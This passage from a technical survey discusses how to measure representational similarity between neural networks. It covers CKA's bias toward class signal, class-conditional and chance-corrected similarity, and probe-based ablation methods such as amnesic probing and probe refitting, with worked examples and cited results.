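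The results also varied by task. In one test, the training data contained artificial shortcuts that predicted the label with varying reliability. CKA perfectly separated the resulting groups of ResNet18 image classifiers, with a score of 1.00, but scored 0.38 on BERT, where scores for the 24 measures ranged from 0.27 to 0.64. Among models that differed only in their seed, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.36 for ResNet18 and −0.06 for BERT. These weak correlations fit Shkolnikov's finding that similarity poorly predicts gaps in probe scores.

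Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested which measures best recognise a model's family. They compared 35 vision models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each measure, they calculated

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}},$$

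where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarity scores within a family or between families. RSA separated the families best, with a $d'$ of 3.95. Soft matching, which pairs up individual features, reached 3.59, and Procrustes distance 3.03. Predicting one representation from the other by unrestricted linear regression came last at 2.02. Avitan and Golan had likewise found that less flexible fits made it easier to identify which model had generated the data.

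Wu and colleagues did not test CKA, and RSA's advantage may not carry over to it, because RSA ranks the distances, which reduces the influence of the largest ones, and CKA does not. Their criterion also assumes that models from the same family should be more alike than models from different families. If two families learned the same features, a measure that correctly rated them as similar would score badly.

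### When similar outputs guarantee similar representations

Comparing two models' full output probabilities uses more information than comparing their accuracy, and under some conditions it constrains their representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) covers models that compute a vector $f(x)$ for each input and a vector $g(y)$ for each label. The logit of a label is the dot product $f(x)^\top g(y)$, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Language models have this form, with the possible next tokens as labels.

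Earlier work had shown that an invertible linear map connects the representations of two such models if they give exactly the same probabilities for every input. The result requires more labels than dimensions, and outputs varied enough to use all the dimensions. Separately trained models never match exactly, so Nielsen and colleagues asked what follows if their outputs are only close.

The answer depends on how we measure closeness. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each label by its probability. If one model gives an unlikely label a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the KL divergence barely changes, but the label's log-probability differs by 6.9. Such differences can add up to a very different representation. Nielsen and colleagues therefore use the logit distance

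$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x) - u'(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ are the two models' logits for input $x$, shifted to average zero. They prove that the mean canonical correlation between the representations, which is 1 when a linear map connects them, is at least

$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of dimensions and $\mu_m$ is the $m$-th largest variance among the principal components of the first model's logits. The guarantee is weak if that model barely uses one of its dimensions.

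A small KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no probability falls below some minimum $\tau$. In that case

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.001$, the factor is about 190,000, so even a KL divergence of 0.001 allows a squared logit distance of 190. The bound therefore has little practical use.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified artificial images of birds into 33 species, and its representation also encoded one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs for the species. The researchers then used linear probes to try to read the attribute from each model.

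| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The students tie on species, but the one trained on KL divergence has lost almost all linear access to the attribute, on which guessing would score 0.03. Its mean canonical correlation with the teacher is still 0.79, so a fairly high similarity score doesn't rule out this loss.

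The guarantee doesn't help when two models tie on a coarse target, because it requires more labels than dimensions. With two classes, that excludes any representation with more than one dimension. The guarantee also allows any invertible linear map, so two models can satisfy it perfectly and still have a low CKA, as $A$ and $(0.1c,\; s)$ do.

### CKA of the two example feature sets

$A = (3c,\; s)$ and $B = (3c,\; t)$ show the opposite failure. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain their values for the eight equally likely combinations of $c$, $s$ and $t$. Every column already has an average of zero. The variables are independent, so the only nonzero covariance between a feature of $A$ and a feature of $B$ is that of $3c$ with itself:

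$$\frac{X^\top Y}{8} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{X^\top X}{8} = \frac{Y^\top Y}{8} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The factors of 8 cancel, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{9^2}{\sqrt{9^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{9^2 + 1^2}} = \frac{81}{82} \approx 0.988.$$

The subclass and the background are unrelated, but this lowers the CKA score by only 0.012 because the class has nine times the variance of the other coordinate, and CKA squares that ratio. The score is therefore much higher between $A$ and $B$, which lacks the subclass, than between $A$ and $(0.1c,\; s)$, which contains the same information as $A$.

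The other measures show the difference more clearly. The Procrustes distance is 0.2 on its scale from 0 to 2. RSA with a rank correlation gives 0.76 over the 28 pairs of inputs, because ranking ignores how much larger the distances between classes are than the distances within them.

The CKA is exactly 81/82 for the whole population, so more data would not lower it, and neither debiasing nor shuffling would correct it. The high score comes entirely from the class averages, which one can subtract before comparing the representations.

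## Similarity measured within each class

Class-conditional similarity compares two representations using only the differences between inputs of the same class. It is useful for representations like $A = (3c,\; s)$ and $B = (3c,\; t)$. A linear probe for the class $c$ is equally accurate on both, and their CKA is 0.988, but $A$ also stores the subclass $s$ while $B$ stores the background $t$.

Write $X = M_X + R_X$ for the earlier split of a centred representation into class averages and residuals. If we split $Y$ in the same way,

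$$X^\top Y = M_X^\top M_Y + R_X^\top R_Y.$$

The cross terms cancel, as they did for the variances. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared entries of $X^\top Y$. The class averages largely determine the score if they produce much larger entries than the residuals do.

To see how quickly this happens, let the class signal have strength $a$, so that $A = (ac,\; s)$ and $B = (ac,\; t)$. The class averages contribute $a^2$ to one entry of the covariance between $A$ and $B$. The residuals contribute nothing, because $s$ and $t$ are independent. Therefore

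$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{a^4}{a^4 + 1}.$$

| $a$ | Between-class share of variance | CKA | CKA of the residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.94 | 0 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.988 | 0 |

The class signal dominates even more when the within-class variance is spread over many directions. Suppose $a = 1$ and each representation has 100 residual features, each with variance 0.01 and unrelated to those of the other representation. Half of the variance still lies within the classes. But CKA squares the variances, so the residuals add only $100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01$ to the denominator, and CKA is $1/1.01$, or about 0.99.

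### Photographs of dogs

In 2026, the Re-Align workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR ran a challenge that tested this on real models. In one track, participants chose 1,000 images to make about 140 vision models disagree as much as possible, scored as 1 minus the mean CKA over all pairs of models. In the other, they chose 20 models to maximize the mean CKA on a fixed set of images. *Dogs aren't Cars*, which presents the winning results from both tracks, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and that agreement about categories dominates whenever the images span many categories.

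The winning images were all of dogs and their wild relatives. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* justifies this choice with the same split into class averages and residuals. If all images belong to one class, there is only one class average, and the centring step of CKA removes it. The candidates were 6,250 ImageNet photographs of 118 dog breeds and seven wild canids. The final 1,000 scored 0.5544, so the mean CKA was about 0.446.

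This low value reflects both the restriction to dogs and the use of an optimiser, which searched the candidates for the images that most reduced CKA among 25 models. Without a score for random photographs of dogs, or for equally optimised photographs of mixed subjects, we can't tell how much each step contributed. The restriction removes the categorical signal only for categories broader than dogs, although *Dogs aren't Cars* describes that signal as entirely removed. The 125 kinds of canid are separate ImageNet classes, so models that learned to distinguish them may still agree on the averages for each breed.

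Narrowing the set of images doesn't always lower CKA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that models trained with labels had very similar representations on Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, but much less similar ones on ImageNet, which is far broader. Perhaps the difference between cats and dogs dominates the representations on Pets, while the models arrange the averages of ImageNet's 1,000 classes differently.

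In the track for choosing models, a set of 20 mostly small convolutional networks won with a mean CKA of 0.759, compared with 0.556 for the baseline. On the winning team's own test images, the small networks reached 0.65 and a set of vision transformers reached only 0.39, although the team had expected transformers to be the most alike. Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* suggests that small networks lack the capacity to develop distinctive representations. *Dogs aren't Cars* adds that they rely on the class signal that any competent classifier produces. Removing the class averages would be a good test of this explanation, because the small networks' similarity should then drop sharply if it is correct.

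Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion about vision and language models. They attribute the similarity that remains in their tests to coarse overlap in meaning rather than consistent fine-grained structure.

### Three ways to remove the class signal

The most direct procedure is to compute CKA separately for each class, using only its members. Centring then subtracts the class average automatically. The scores show for which classes the two representations differ, but each score uses only a fraction of the data.

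Another procedure pools the residuals. We subtract each class's average from its members, combine the residuals into one matrix per representation, and compute a single CKA. This uses all the data at once, but classes with large residual variance have more influence on the result. It also requires the two representations to be related in the same way in every class.

Pooling residuals across classes can hide similarity within each class. In the representation $D = (3c,\; cs)$, the second coordinate is $s$ for animals and $-s$ for objects. Within either class, $A$ and $D$ separate exactly the same inputs, so CKA is 1. In the pooled residuals, the positive correlation among animals cancels the negative one among objects, so CKA is 0.

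Which score is better depends on what $s$ means. If $s$ distinguishes cats from dogs in one class and cars from boats in the other, its sign in each class is arbitrary, and the separate scores are more sensible. But if $s$ means the same thing in both classes, such as whether the subject faces left or right, the pooled score reflects a real difference. A linear probe for $s$ trained only on animals would classify every object correctly in $A$ and incorrectly in $D$.

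The remaining procedure works on the similarity matrices $K$ and $L$ that CKA compares. It takes a matrix $K^0$ of similarities that both representations might share, and subtracts as much of it as a regression can explain:

$$\tilde K = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij} K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} (K^0_{ij})^2}.$$

We do the same for $L$, then compute CKA from $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$. To remove the class signal, we can set $K^0_{ij}$ to 1 if inputs $i$ and $j$ belong to the same class and to 0 otherwise, then centre the matrix.

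With more than two classes, this regression removes less than subtracting the averages does, because the matrix $K^0$ treats all classes as equally far apart. If two networks both place cats closer to dogs than to cars, this shared pattern still contributes to the score. The advantage of regression is that $K^0$ can describe any kind of similarity, including one that needs no labels.

The table compares $A$ with three other representations.

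| Compared with $A$ | Ordinary CKA | Each class separately | Pooled residuals | Class matrix regressed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B = (3c,\; t)$ | 0.988 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $D = (3c,\; cs)$ | 0.988 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0.1c,\; s)$ | 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three procedures show that $A$ and $B$ share only the class. They also show that $A$ and its rescaled version store the same subclass, which ordinary CKA does not show because the class signals differ so much in size.

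### Regressing out input similarity

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduced this regression to solve a different problem. Images with similar pixels tend to remain similar in the first layers of any network, even one with random weights, so Cui and colleagues used the similarity of the raw inputs as $K^0$.

They illustrated the problem with 20 images from CIFAR-10 and the first layer of ResNet-18. To make two random networks, they added large random noise to every weight of a pretrained one. These had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. After the regression, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. (The subtraction can leave $\tilde K$ with negative eigenvalues, which no matrix of dot products can have, so Cui and colleagues set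 these to zero before computing CKA.)

A larger test compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. A pair counted as detected if its similarity was above the 95% range for random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA detected none of the pairs when the random networks were made by adding noise, and 28% when they were made by shuffling weights. The corrected version detected every pair in both cases, but from the fifth block onwards, neither version detected more than 4%.

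Cui and colleagues also tested the correction on a language model fine-tuned on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian text. They used CKA to measure how similar each fine-tuned version remained to the original model. The correction raised the rank correlation between this similarity and the language's similarity to English from −0.36 to 0.92, though with only four languages. On CIFAR-10, the correction hardly changed how well CKA predicted differences in accuracy on corrupted images, raising the average rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

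Removing input similarity doesn't reliably separate feature sets that tie on a coarse target. Pixel similarity depends little on whether a photograph shows an animal, so removing it would leave most of the class signal. If pixel similarity depends only on the background in the example with $A$ and $B$, the regression removes $t$ from $B$ and leaves $A$ unchanged, and CKA rises from 0.988 to 0.994. To separate such feature sets, $K^0$ has to describe the classes.

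### Neural collapse

Comparing residuals only makes sense if networks represent something systematic within a class. Neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, is a reason to doubt this. It occurs in the last layer of classifiers when training continues long after they have stopped making errors on the training set. The members of each class converge on their class average, and the averages become equally far apart. A common measure of the convergence is

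$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariance matrices within and between classes. The pseudo-inverse $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ inverts $\Sigma_B$ only along directions in which the class averages differ. As collapse proceeds, $\mathrm{NC}_1$ falls towards zero.

In a fully collapsed network, all residuals are zero and the similarity matrix depends only on the labels. Any two such networks trained on the same classes have a CKA of 1. But $\mathrm{NC}_1$ can be zero even when the residuals are nonzero. In $A$, the class averages differ only along the first coordinate, which has no within-class variance. So $\mathrm{NC}_1$ is zero, although $A$ encodes the subclass perfectly.

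In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. The last layer showed neural collapse into five clusters, but within each cluster, images from the same original class were still closer to each other than to images from the other class.

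Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the ten classes without using their labels. For each merged class, they reduced the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar points close together, and split the result into two clusters. They trained a linear probe on the full representations with the cluster assignments as labels. The probe identified the ten original classes in the test set with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a probe trained on the true labels. Guessing from the merged class alone would give 50% accuracy. The structure was still present after 1,000 passes through the training data.

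Small residuals can therefore contain a good deal of information, but not in every network. Yang and colleagues found this structure in ResNet and DenseNet architectures but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay. Networks trained on the same coarse labels can differ in whether they separate the finer classes, and class-conditional similarity could detect this difference.

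The merged classes were also unusually easy to separate, since airplanes and dogs look very different. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100, the separation was weaker. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped within the vehicle group, though both stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. Random groups of the same size gave much clearer clusters. Most coarse targets have natural classes, so 93% is probably too optimistic for them.

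In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two and trained a network on the 20 labels. The network eventually separated the random halves in its training data, although nothing in the images distinguished them. Residuals on training images can therefore reflect memorised labels, so it's safer to compute within-class similarity on held-out images.

### Within-class information in patient neurons

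In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on over 100,000 microscope images of neurons grown from stem cells. The network classified neurons as healthy or as having one of three Parkinson's disease mutations, and a linear probe on its final features was 90.3% accurate. To compare networks trained from different random seeds, they computed CKA for each class and for all classes together, using 2,500 images per class, and described the similarity as robust. Only the class-level scores can show whether the networks agree on more than the four labels.

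Park and colleagues also tested whether the variation within a class was meaningful. Within each mutation group, they predicted the fraction of nuclear area in an image that belonged to dying cells, a quantity never used as a training label. The best layer gave an $R^2$ of up to 0.52. The last layer did much worse, probably because training had removed much of the variation that didn't help to identify the mutation. The CKA scores came from this last layer, so they are weak evidence about whether the runs also agree on the richer features in earlier layers.

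Predicting the same target within a class revealed a difference between two feature sets with nearly equal probe accuracy. Probes for the four classes scored 89.9% on the latents of a sparse autoencoder and 90.3% on the network's final features. But for neurons with a mutation in the gene *LRRK2*, the $R^2$ for cell death was 0.345 with the latents and 0.288 with the activations from which the autoencoder had computed them. Park and colleagues reduced both to 250 principal components, so the autoencoder's larger number of variables doesn't directly explain the gain. They attribute the gain to the autoencoder separating concepts that overlap in the activations. The latents are nonlinear functions of the activations, which may also have helped a linear regression.

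### Chance similarity in small classes

Splitting the data by class increases CKA's upward bias. With $d$ features and $n$ inputs, the chance level is about $d/(n+d)$, which rises as $n$ falls. In the study by Park and colleagues, which used 512 features, the chance level is at most about 0.05 for all 10,000 images but 0.17 for the 2,500 images of one class. The class-level and global scores therefore need different baselines.

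The problem can be much worse when each class has few images. With 1,000 images split evenly among 100 classes and 512 features of equal variance, chance similarity within a class is about 0.98, compared with about 0.36 for the pooled residuals. With two images per class, CKA is always exactly 1, because centring makes the two rows negatives of each other in any representation.

Gröger and colleagues show that this inflation also occurs when two representations have a real signal in common, so even a high score can be inflated. A measure based on nearest neighbours depends less on the number of features. Two unrelated representations share, on average, a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours, regardless of $d$, which is about 0.10 for ten neighbours in a class of 100.

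Debiased CKA also removes much of the inflation, but the usual formula needs at least four inputs per class. The formula also assumes that rows are independent, which pooled residuals are not, because the residuals within each class sum to zero. This dependence is minor in large classes but serious in classes of only a few images.

### Shuffling within classes

Restricted shuffling provides a baseline without these assumptions. Gröger and colleagues note that shuffles of grouped inputs must preserve the groups, so for class-conditional similarity we shuffle the rows of $Y$ only within each class. This breaks the connection between the residuals but leaves the class averages unchanged.

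The restricted shuffle works even with ordinary CKA, because the shuffled scores still include the class averages' full contribution. Shuffling leaves the CKA between $A$ and $B$ at about 0.988, so their original score is no higher than the baseline. It lowers the CKA between $A$ and an identical copy from 1 to about 0.988. After calibration against this baseline, $A$ and $B$ score about 0, while $A$ and its copy score 1.

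To test for significance, we count how many of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the original. With $N$ shuffles, the $p$-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled scores} \ge \text{original score}\}}{N + 1}.$$

With 200 shuffles, the permutation test's p-value can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005. This may be too high if we test 100 classes and correct for multiple comparisons, so a study with many classes needs more shuffles or a single pooled test.

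### A ceiling from repeated training

A low within-class score can also be misleading, because some of the residual variation may differ between training runs of the same model. Suppose that two runs both store $s$ in the second coordinate, each with its own independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The CKA of their residuals is

$$\frac{1}{(1+\sigma^2)^2}.$$

If the noise has as much variance as $s$, this is only 0.25. Two different models with a score of 0.25 might then be as similar as two runs of one model.

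To find this ceiling, we can train each model twice and compare the runs. Let $X'$ and $Y'$ be the representations from the repeated runs, and let $\kappa$ be the CKA of the residuals after a correction for chance. We can then report

$$\frac{\kappa(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\kappa(X,X')\,\kappa(Y,Y')}}.$$

If both models store the same $s$ with different amounts of noise, the ratio is 1. With many features, the ratio is only a rough guide, and it becomes unstable when the repeated runs barely agree, which also makes the residuals a poor basis for comparing the models.

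Repeated runs matter especially for sparse autoencoders. Chanin found that some probing scores varied far more with the training seed than with the choice between similar designs. A large pretrained network may have no second run to compare with. We can still retrain the autoencoder on the same activations, but that gives a similarity ceiling only for the autoencoder.

### Confounds and the choice of labels

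Two representations that each store a different property may still look similar within a class if those properties are correlated in the data. In the running example, the subclass and the background are independent. Suppose instead that 90% of cats are indoors and 90% of dogs are outdoors, with the same pattern for the objects. The correlation between $s$ and $t$ is then 0.8, and the within-class CKA of $A$ and $B$ is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Shuffling within classes would show that this is well above chance. But the similarity comes from the choice of photographs, and it disappears if we select them so that $s$ and $t$ are independent.

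*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this dependence on the inputs with two artificial systems. One measures similarity by the distance between inputs and the other by the angle between them. The two systems' similarity matrices were highly correlated for a set of birds and bicycles, but the correlation was low for dogs and airplanes. Dujmović and colleagues warn that regressing out confounds may not be enough when researchers don't know what the confounds are.

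Microscope images have confounds of this kind. Park and colleagues used images of neurons from several cell lines and culture plates, and cut each image into an 8 × 8 grid of patches. Patches from one plate may look alike for technical reasons, and two networks may both encode this resemblance. If we shuffle freely within a mutation group, the shared plate information counts as similarity above chance. Shuffling only among patches from the same cell line and plate would keep it in the baseline. Park and colleagues balanced cell lines and plates during training, which should make the networks less likely to use them as shortcuts but doesn't guarantee that the features are independent of them.

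The result also depends on how finely the labels divide the inputs. If the labels are too coarse, differences between smaller classes remain in the residuals. Two encoders that both distinguish dog breeds may then have a high CKA within the class of dogs even if they agree on nothing finer, just as $A$ and $B$ do over all inputs. Labels that are too fine remove the structure we want to compare. For example, if we subtract separate averages for cats, dogs, cars and boats, the residuals of $A$ are all zero, and CKA becomes zero divided by zero.

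When the labels form a hierarchy, computing the similarity at several levels helps show where it drops. If two encoders agree on animals and on dogs but not on breeds, their chance-corrected score should stay high within animals and fall within dogs. The score for $A$ and $B$ falls to zero as soon as we separate animals from objects.

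## Removing features under controlled conditions

The feature sets $A = (3c,\; s)$ and $B = (3c,\; t)$ have nothing in common within a class, but this doesn't show whether $s$ or $t$ is useful. An ablation tests this by removing features or directions and measuring what changes. Removing features from a probe's input shows what they add to its predictions, while removing directions from a running network's activations shows whether the network's own output depends on them.

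### Probing two feature sets together

To compare $A$ and $B$ in this way, we train one probe on $A$, one on $B$ and one on the two concatenated. The joint score minus the score on $A$ alone shows how much the score drops when we remove $B$. The table gives linear probe accuracy in percent.

| Target | $A$ | $B$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $(c, s)$ | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| $(c, s, t)$ | 50 | 50 | 100 |

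On the eight-way target $(c, s, t)$, sets $A$ and $B$ each score 50% alone, but a joint probe on both scores 100%. If $B$ were a copy of $A$, the joint score would also be 50%. Accuracy on the coarse target $c$ is already saturated, so combining the sets can't raise it, and this test also needs an unsaturated target. A joint linear probe can still miss information that exists only in the combination of the two sets, such as whether $s$ and $t$ agree, which is an XOR.

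Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turn this comparison into a general method. For a representation $R$ and a baseline $R_0$, they compute

$$\mathrm{Perf}([R_0;\, R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([R_0;\, \mathbf{0}]),$$

where the brackets join two feature sets and the zeros only keep the input the same length. The more usual difference, $\mathrm{Perf}(R) - \mathrm{Perf}(R_0)$, penalises $R$ for lacking anything that the baseline has. Suppose that $R$ records the part of speech only for ambiguous words. It would score worse than plain word vectors, because most words aren't ambiguous, yet it contains exactly what the word vectors lack.

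Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo, using its context-free word vectors as the baseline and measuring performance in bits. For coarse parts of speech, layer 1 scored 0.20 and layer 2 scored 0.16 in the usual comparison. The gap was smaller in the conditional comparison, where they scored 0.22 and 0.20. This supports the earlier suggestion that layer 1 does better partly because word identity is easier to read there. In the language encoder RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that word vectors already provide faded in later layers, while the rest persisted much deeper into the network.

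Differences of a hundredth of a bit are too small to interpret. In theory, the conditional value can't be lower than the usual one, because the joint probe can always ignore the baseline. For sentiment on layer 1, however, the conditional value was 0.17 and the usual one was 0.18, which must be estimation error. The joint probe can also overfit more than a probe padded with zeros, because it has more useful inputs. Replacing the zeros with rows of $R$ shuffled across inputs would be a stricter control.

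When $R$ contains an SAE's latents and $R_0$ contains the activations they are computed from, a conditional gain shows only that the latents make some of the information easier to read.

### Deleting latents from a trained probe

Two SAEs can support equally accurate probes even when one probe relies on a few latents and the other on many. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on DINOv2 activations for 10,000 short videos. Their probes distinguished 174 kinds of action, such as pushing something from left to right. They ranked an SAE's 6,144 latents by the size of their weights in the probe, set the highest-ranked to zero, and scored the same probe again. The table shows probe accuracy, in percent, for a standard SAE and a "raster" variant, whose training encouraged neighbouring image patches to activate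 the same latents.

| Latents deleted | Standard, top-ranked | Standard, random | Raster, top-ranked | Raster, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| 50 | 16.3 | 19.2 | 13.3 | 19.3 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 19.2 | 12.8 | 18.5 |
| 500 | 17.3 | 18.7 | 8.5 | 14.9 |

Deleting the top 50 latents of the standard SAE lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, while deleting 50 random ones did not lower it. The raster variant started from almost the same accuracy but lost far more.

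Dokme and Vishwanath did not refit the probe, so the test shows how one probe spreads its weights, not how much information about the action remains in the other latents. With the standard SAE, accuracy rose from 16.3% to 17.4% when they deleted 50 more latents. Deleting more latents can't add information, so the old weights must have been an especially poor fit for the latents that remained after the smaller deletion.

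The random control is also weak. Only 64 latents are active at any patch, so a random set of 50 includes about half an active latent on average. A fairer control would delete random latents that are active as often and as strongly as the top-ranked ones. Dokme and Vishwanath also used the version of each SAE variant that was most sensitive to ablation, which may exaggerate the differences between variants.

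### Erasing a property from a running network

Probing a network for a property doesn't show whether the network uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still read the property from the models' activations.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by erasing a property and watching the network's behaviour. Their method of erasure is iterative nullspace projection:

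1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier uses. For a single direction of length 1, $\hat w$, this replaces each activation vector $h$ with $h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and delete its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

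The rest of the network then runs on the altered activations. Elazar and colleagues did this at the last layer of BERT and measured how often it still predicted the correct word. Without any deletion, the model predicted correctly 94% of the time. All values except the number of directions are percentages.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random deletion |
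|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Probes identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing this information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasure (0.085), although six properties are too few to rule out a real relationship. Belinkov also cites a study in which properties that were easier to extract, as measured by shorter codelengths, had more influence on a model's predictions. Ease of extraction may therefore be a better indicator than accuracy of whether a model uses a property.

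Deleting random dimensions controls for the damage that any deletion of the same size would cause. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing the same number at random did almost as much damage. They also gave the network the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Word-prediction accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also destroyed other useful information.

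*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment for three properties. For two of them, random deletion now did more damage than nullspace projection. For grammatical relations, the projection used 779 directions in a 768-dimensional space, so some must overlap. Random directions overlap less and probably removed more of the space. A fair control should therefore match the number of independent dimensions removed.

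Mean projection deletes far fewer directions. For each class, it deletes the direction of the difference between the class average and the average of all other inputs. All class averages then coincide, so no linear probe can have a lower log loss than one that ignores the activations. Log loss is a convex function of the probe's scores, so replacing every input with its class average cannot increase it. When the averages are equal, this replacement makes all inputs identical, and the probe can do no better than predict the class frequencies.

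Removing 41 directions for grammatical relations by mean projection lowered BERT's word accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got similar results with LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property. These smaller deletions give much clearer evidence that BERT uses the property.

In $A$ and $B$, mean projection for $c$ deletes the first coordinate and leaves $s$ and $t$. Subtracting class averages leaves the same residuals here, but the two operations differ in general. Mean projection applies the same projection to every input and removes all variation along a deleted direction, including any variation within classes.

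### Refitting the probe

A quicker and more common test deletes only the direction of one trained probe. Researchers take a large drop in the network's accuracy as evidence that it used the property, and a small drop as evidence that it didn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property. In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang checks this assumption by training a new probe on the altered activations.

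Jiang trained four-layer networks with 128 activations per layer on three tasks: tracking whether a string has an even or odd number of ones (parity), combining a sequence of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. The networks were transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba, which update a running memory as they process input.

The refitted probes recovered almost completely. On the bracket task, a probe on the transformer's first layer scored 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. On parity, a probe on Mamba's last layer went from 0.987 to 0.988. Refitted accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 networks. Deleting the direction lowered the networks' own accuracy by up to about a third on brackets and by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations. (An appendix gives larger losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the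 transformer, so the exact sizes are uncertain.) Because the property was still readable after the deletion, the size of these losses doesn't show whether the networks depended on it.

Jiang explains the recovery with a representation that stores a label $y$ twice, $h = (y,\; y)$. If the probe uses the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves $(0,\; y)$, so the old probe fails but a new one can recover $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. The deletion also makes the network fail if it uses the first coordinate, but has no effect if it uses the second.

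A probe with a penalty on large weights splits its weight equally between two exact copies of a feature, so deleting its direction removes both. But if the copies have different amounts of noise, a new probe can still decode the feature after the deletion. Suppose $y$ is +1 or −1, and the two copies have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. The best linear probe weights each copy by the inverse of its noise variance, which gives the direction $(9,\; 1)$. Deleting this direction removes most of the first copy but little of the second, and a refitted probe still scores 99.8%. Mean projection instead deletes $(1,\; 1)$, which leaves only noise, and a refitted probe scores 50%.

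Sometimes one direction holds a large share of the readable information. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that deleting one learned direction from a text encoder's activations lowered the $R^2$ for an energy rating from 0.791 to 0.499, though more than half of the explained variance remained.

### What full erasure costs the network

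Jiang then used nullspace projection to delete directions until probes fell to chance or the number of deletions reached a limit. The measure of damage was

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after deletion}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}},$$

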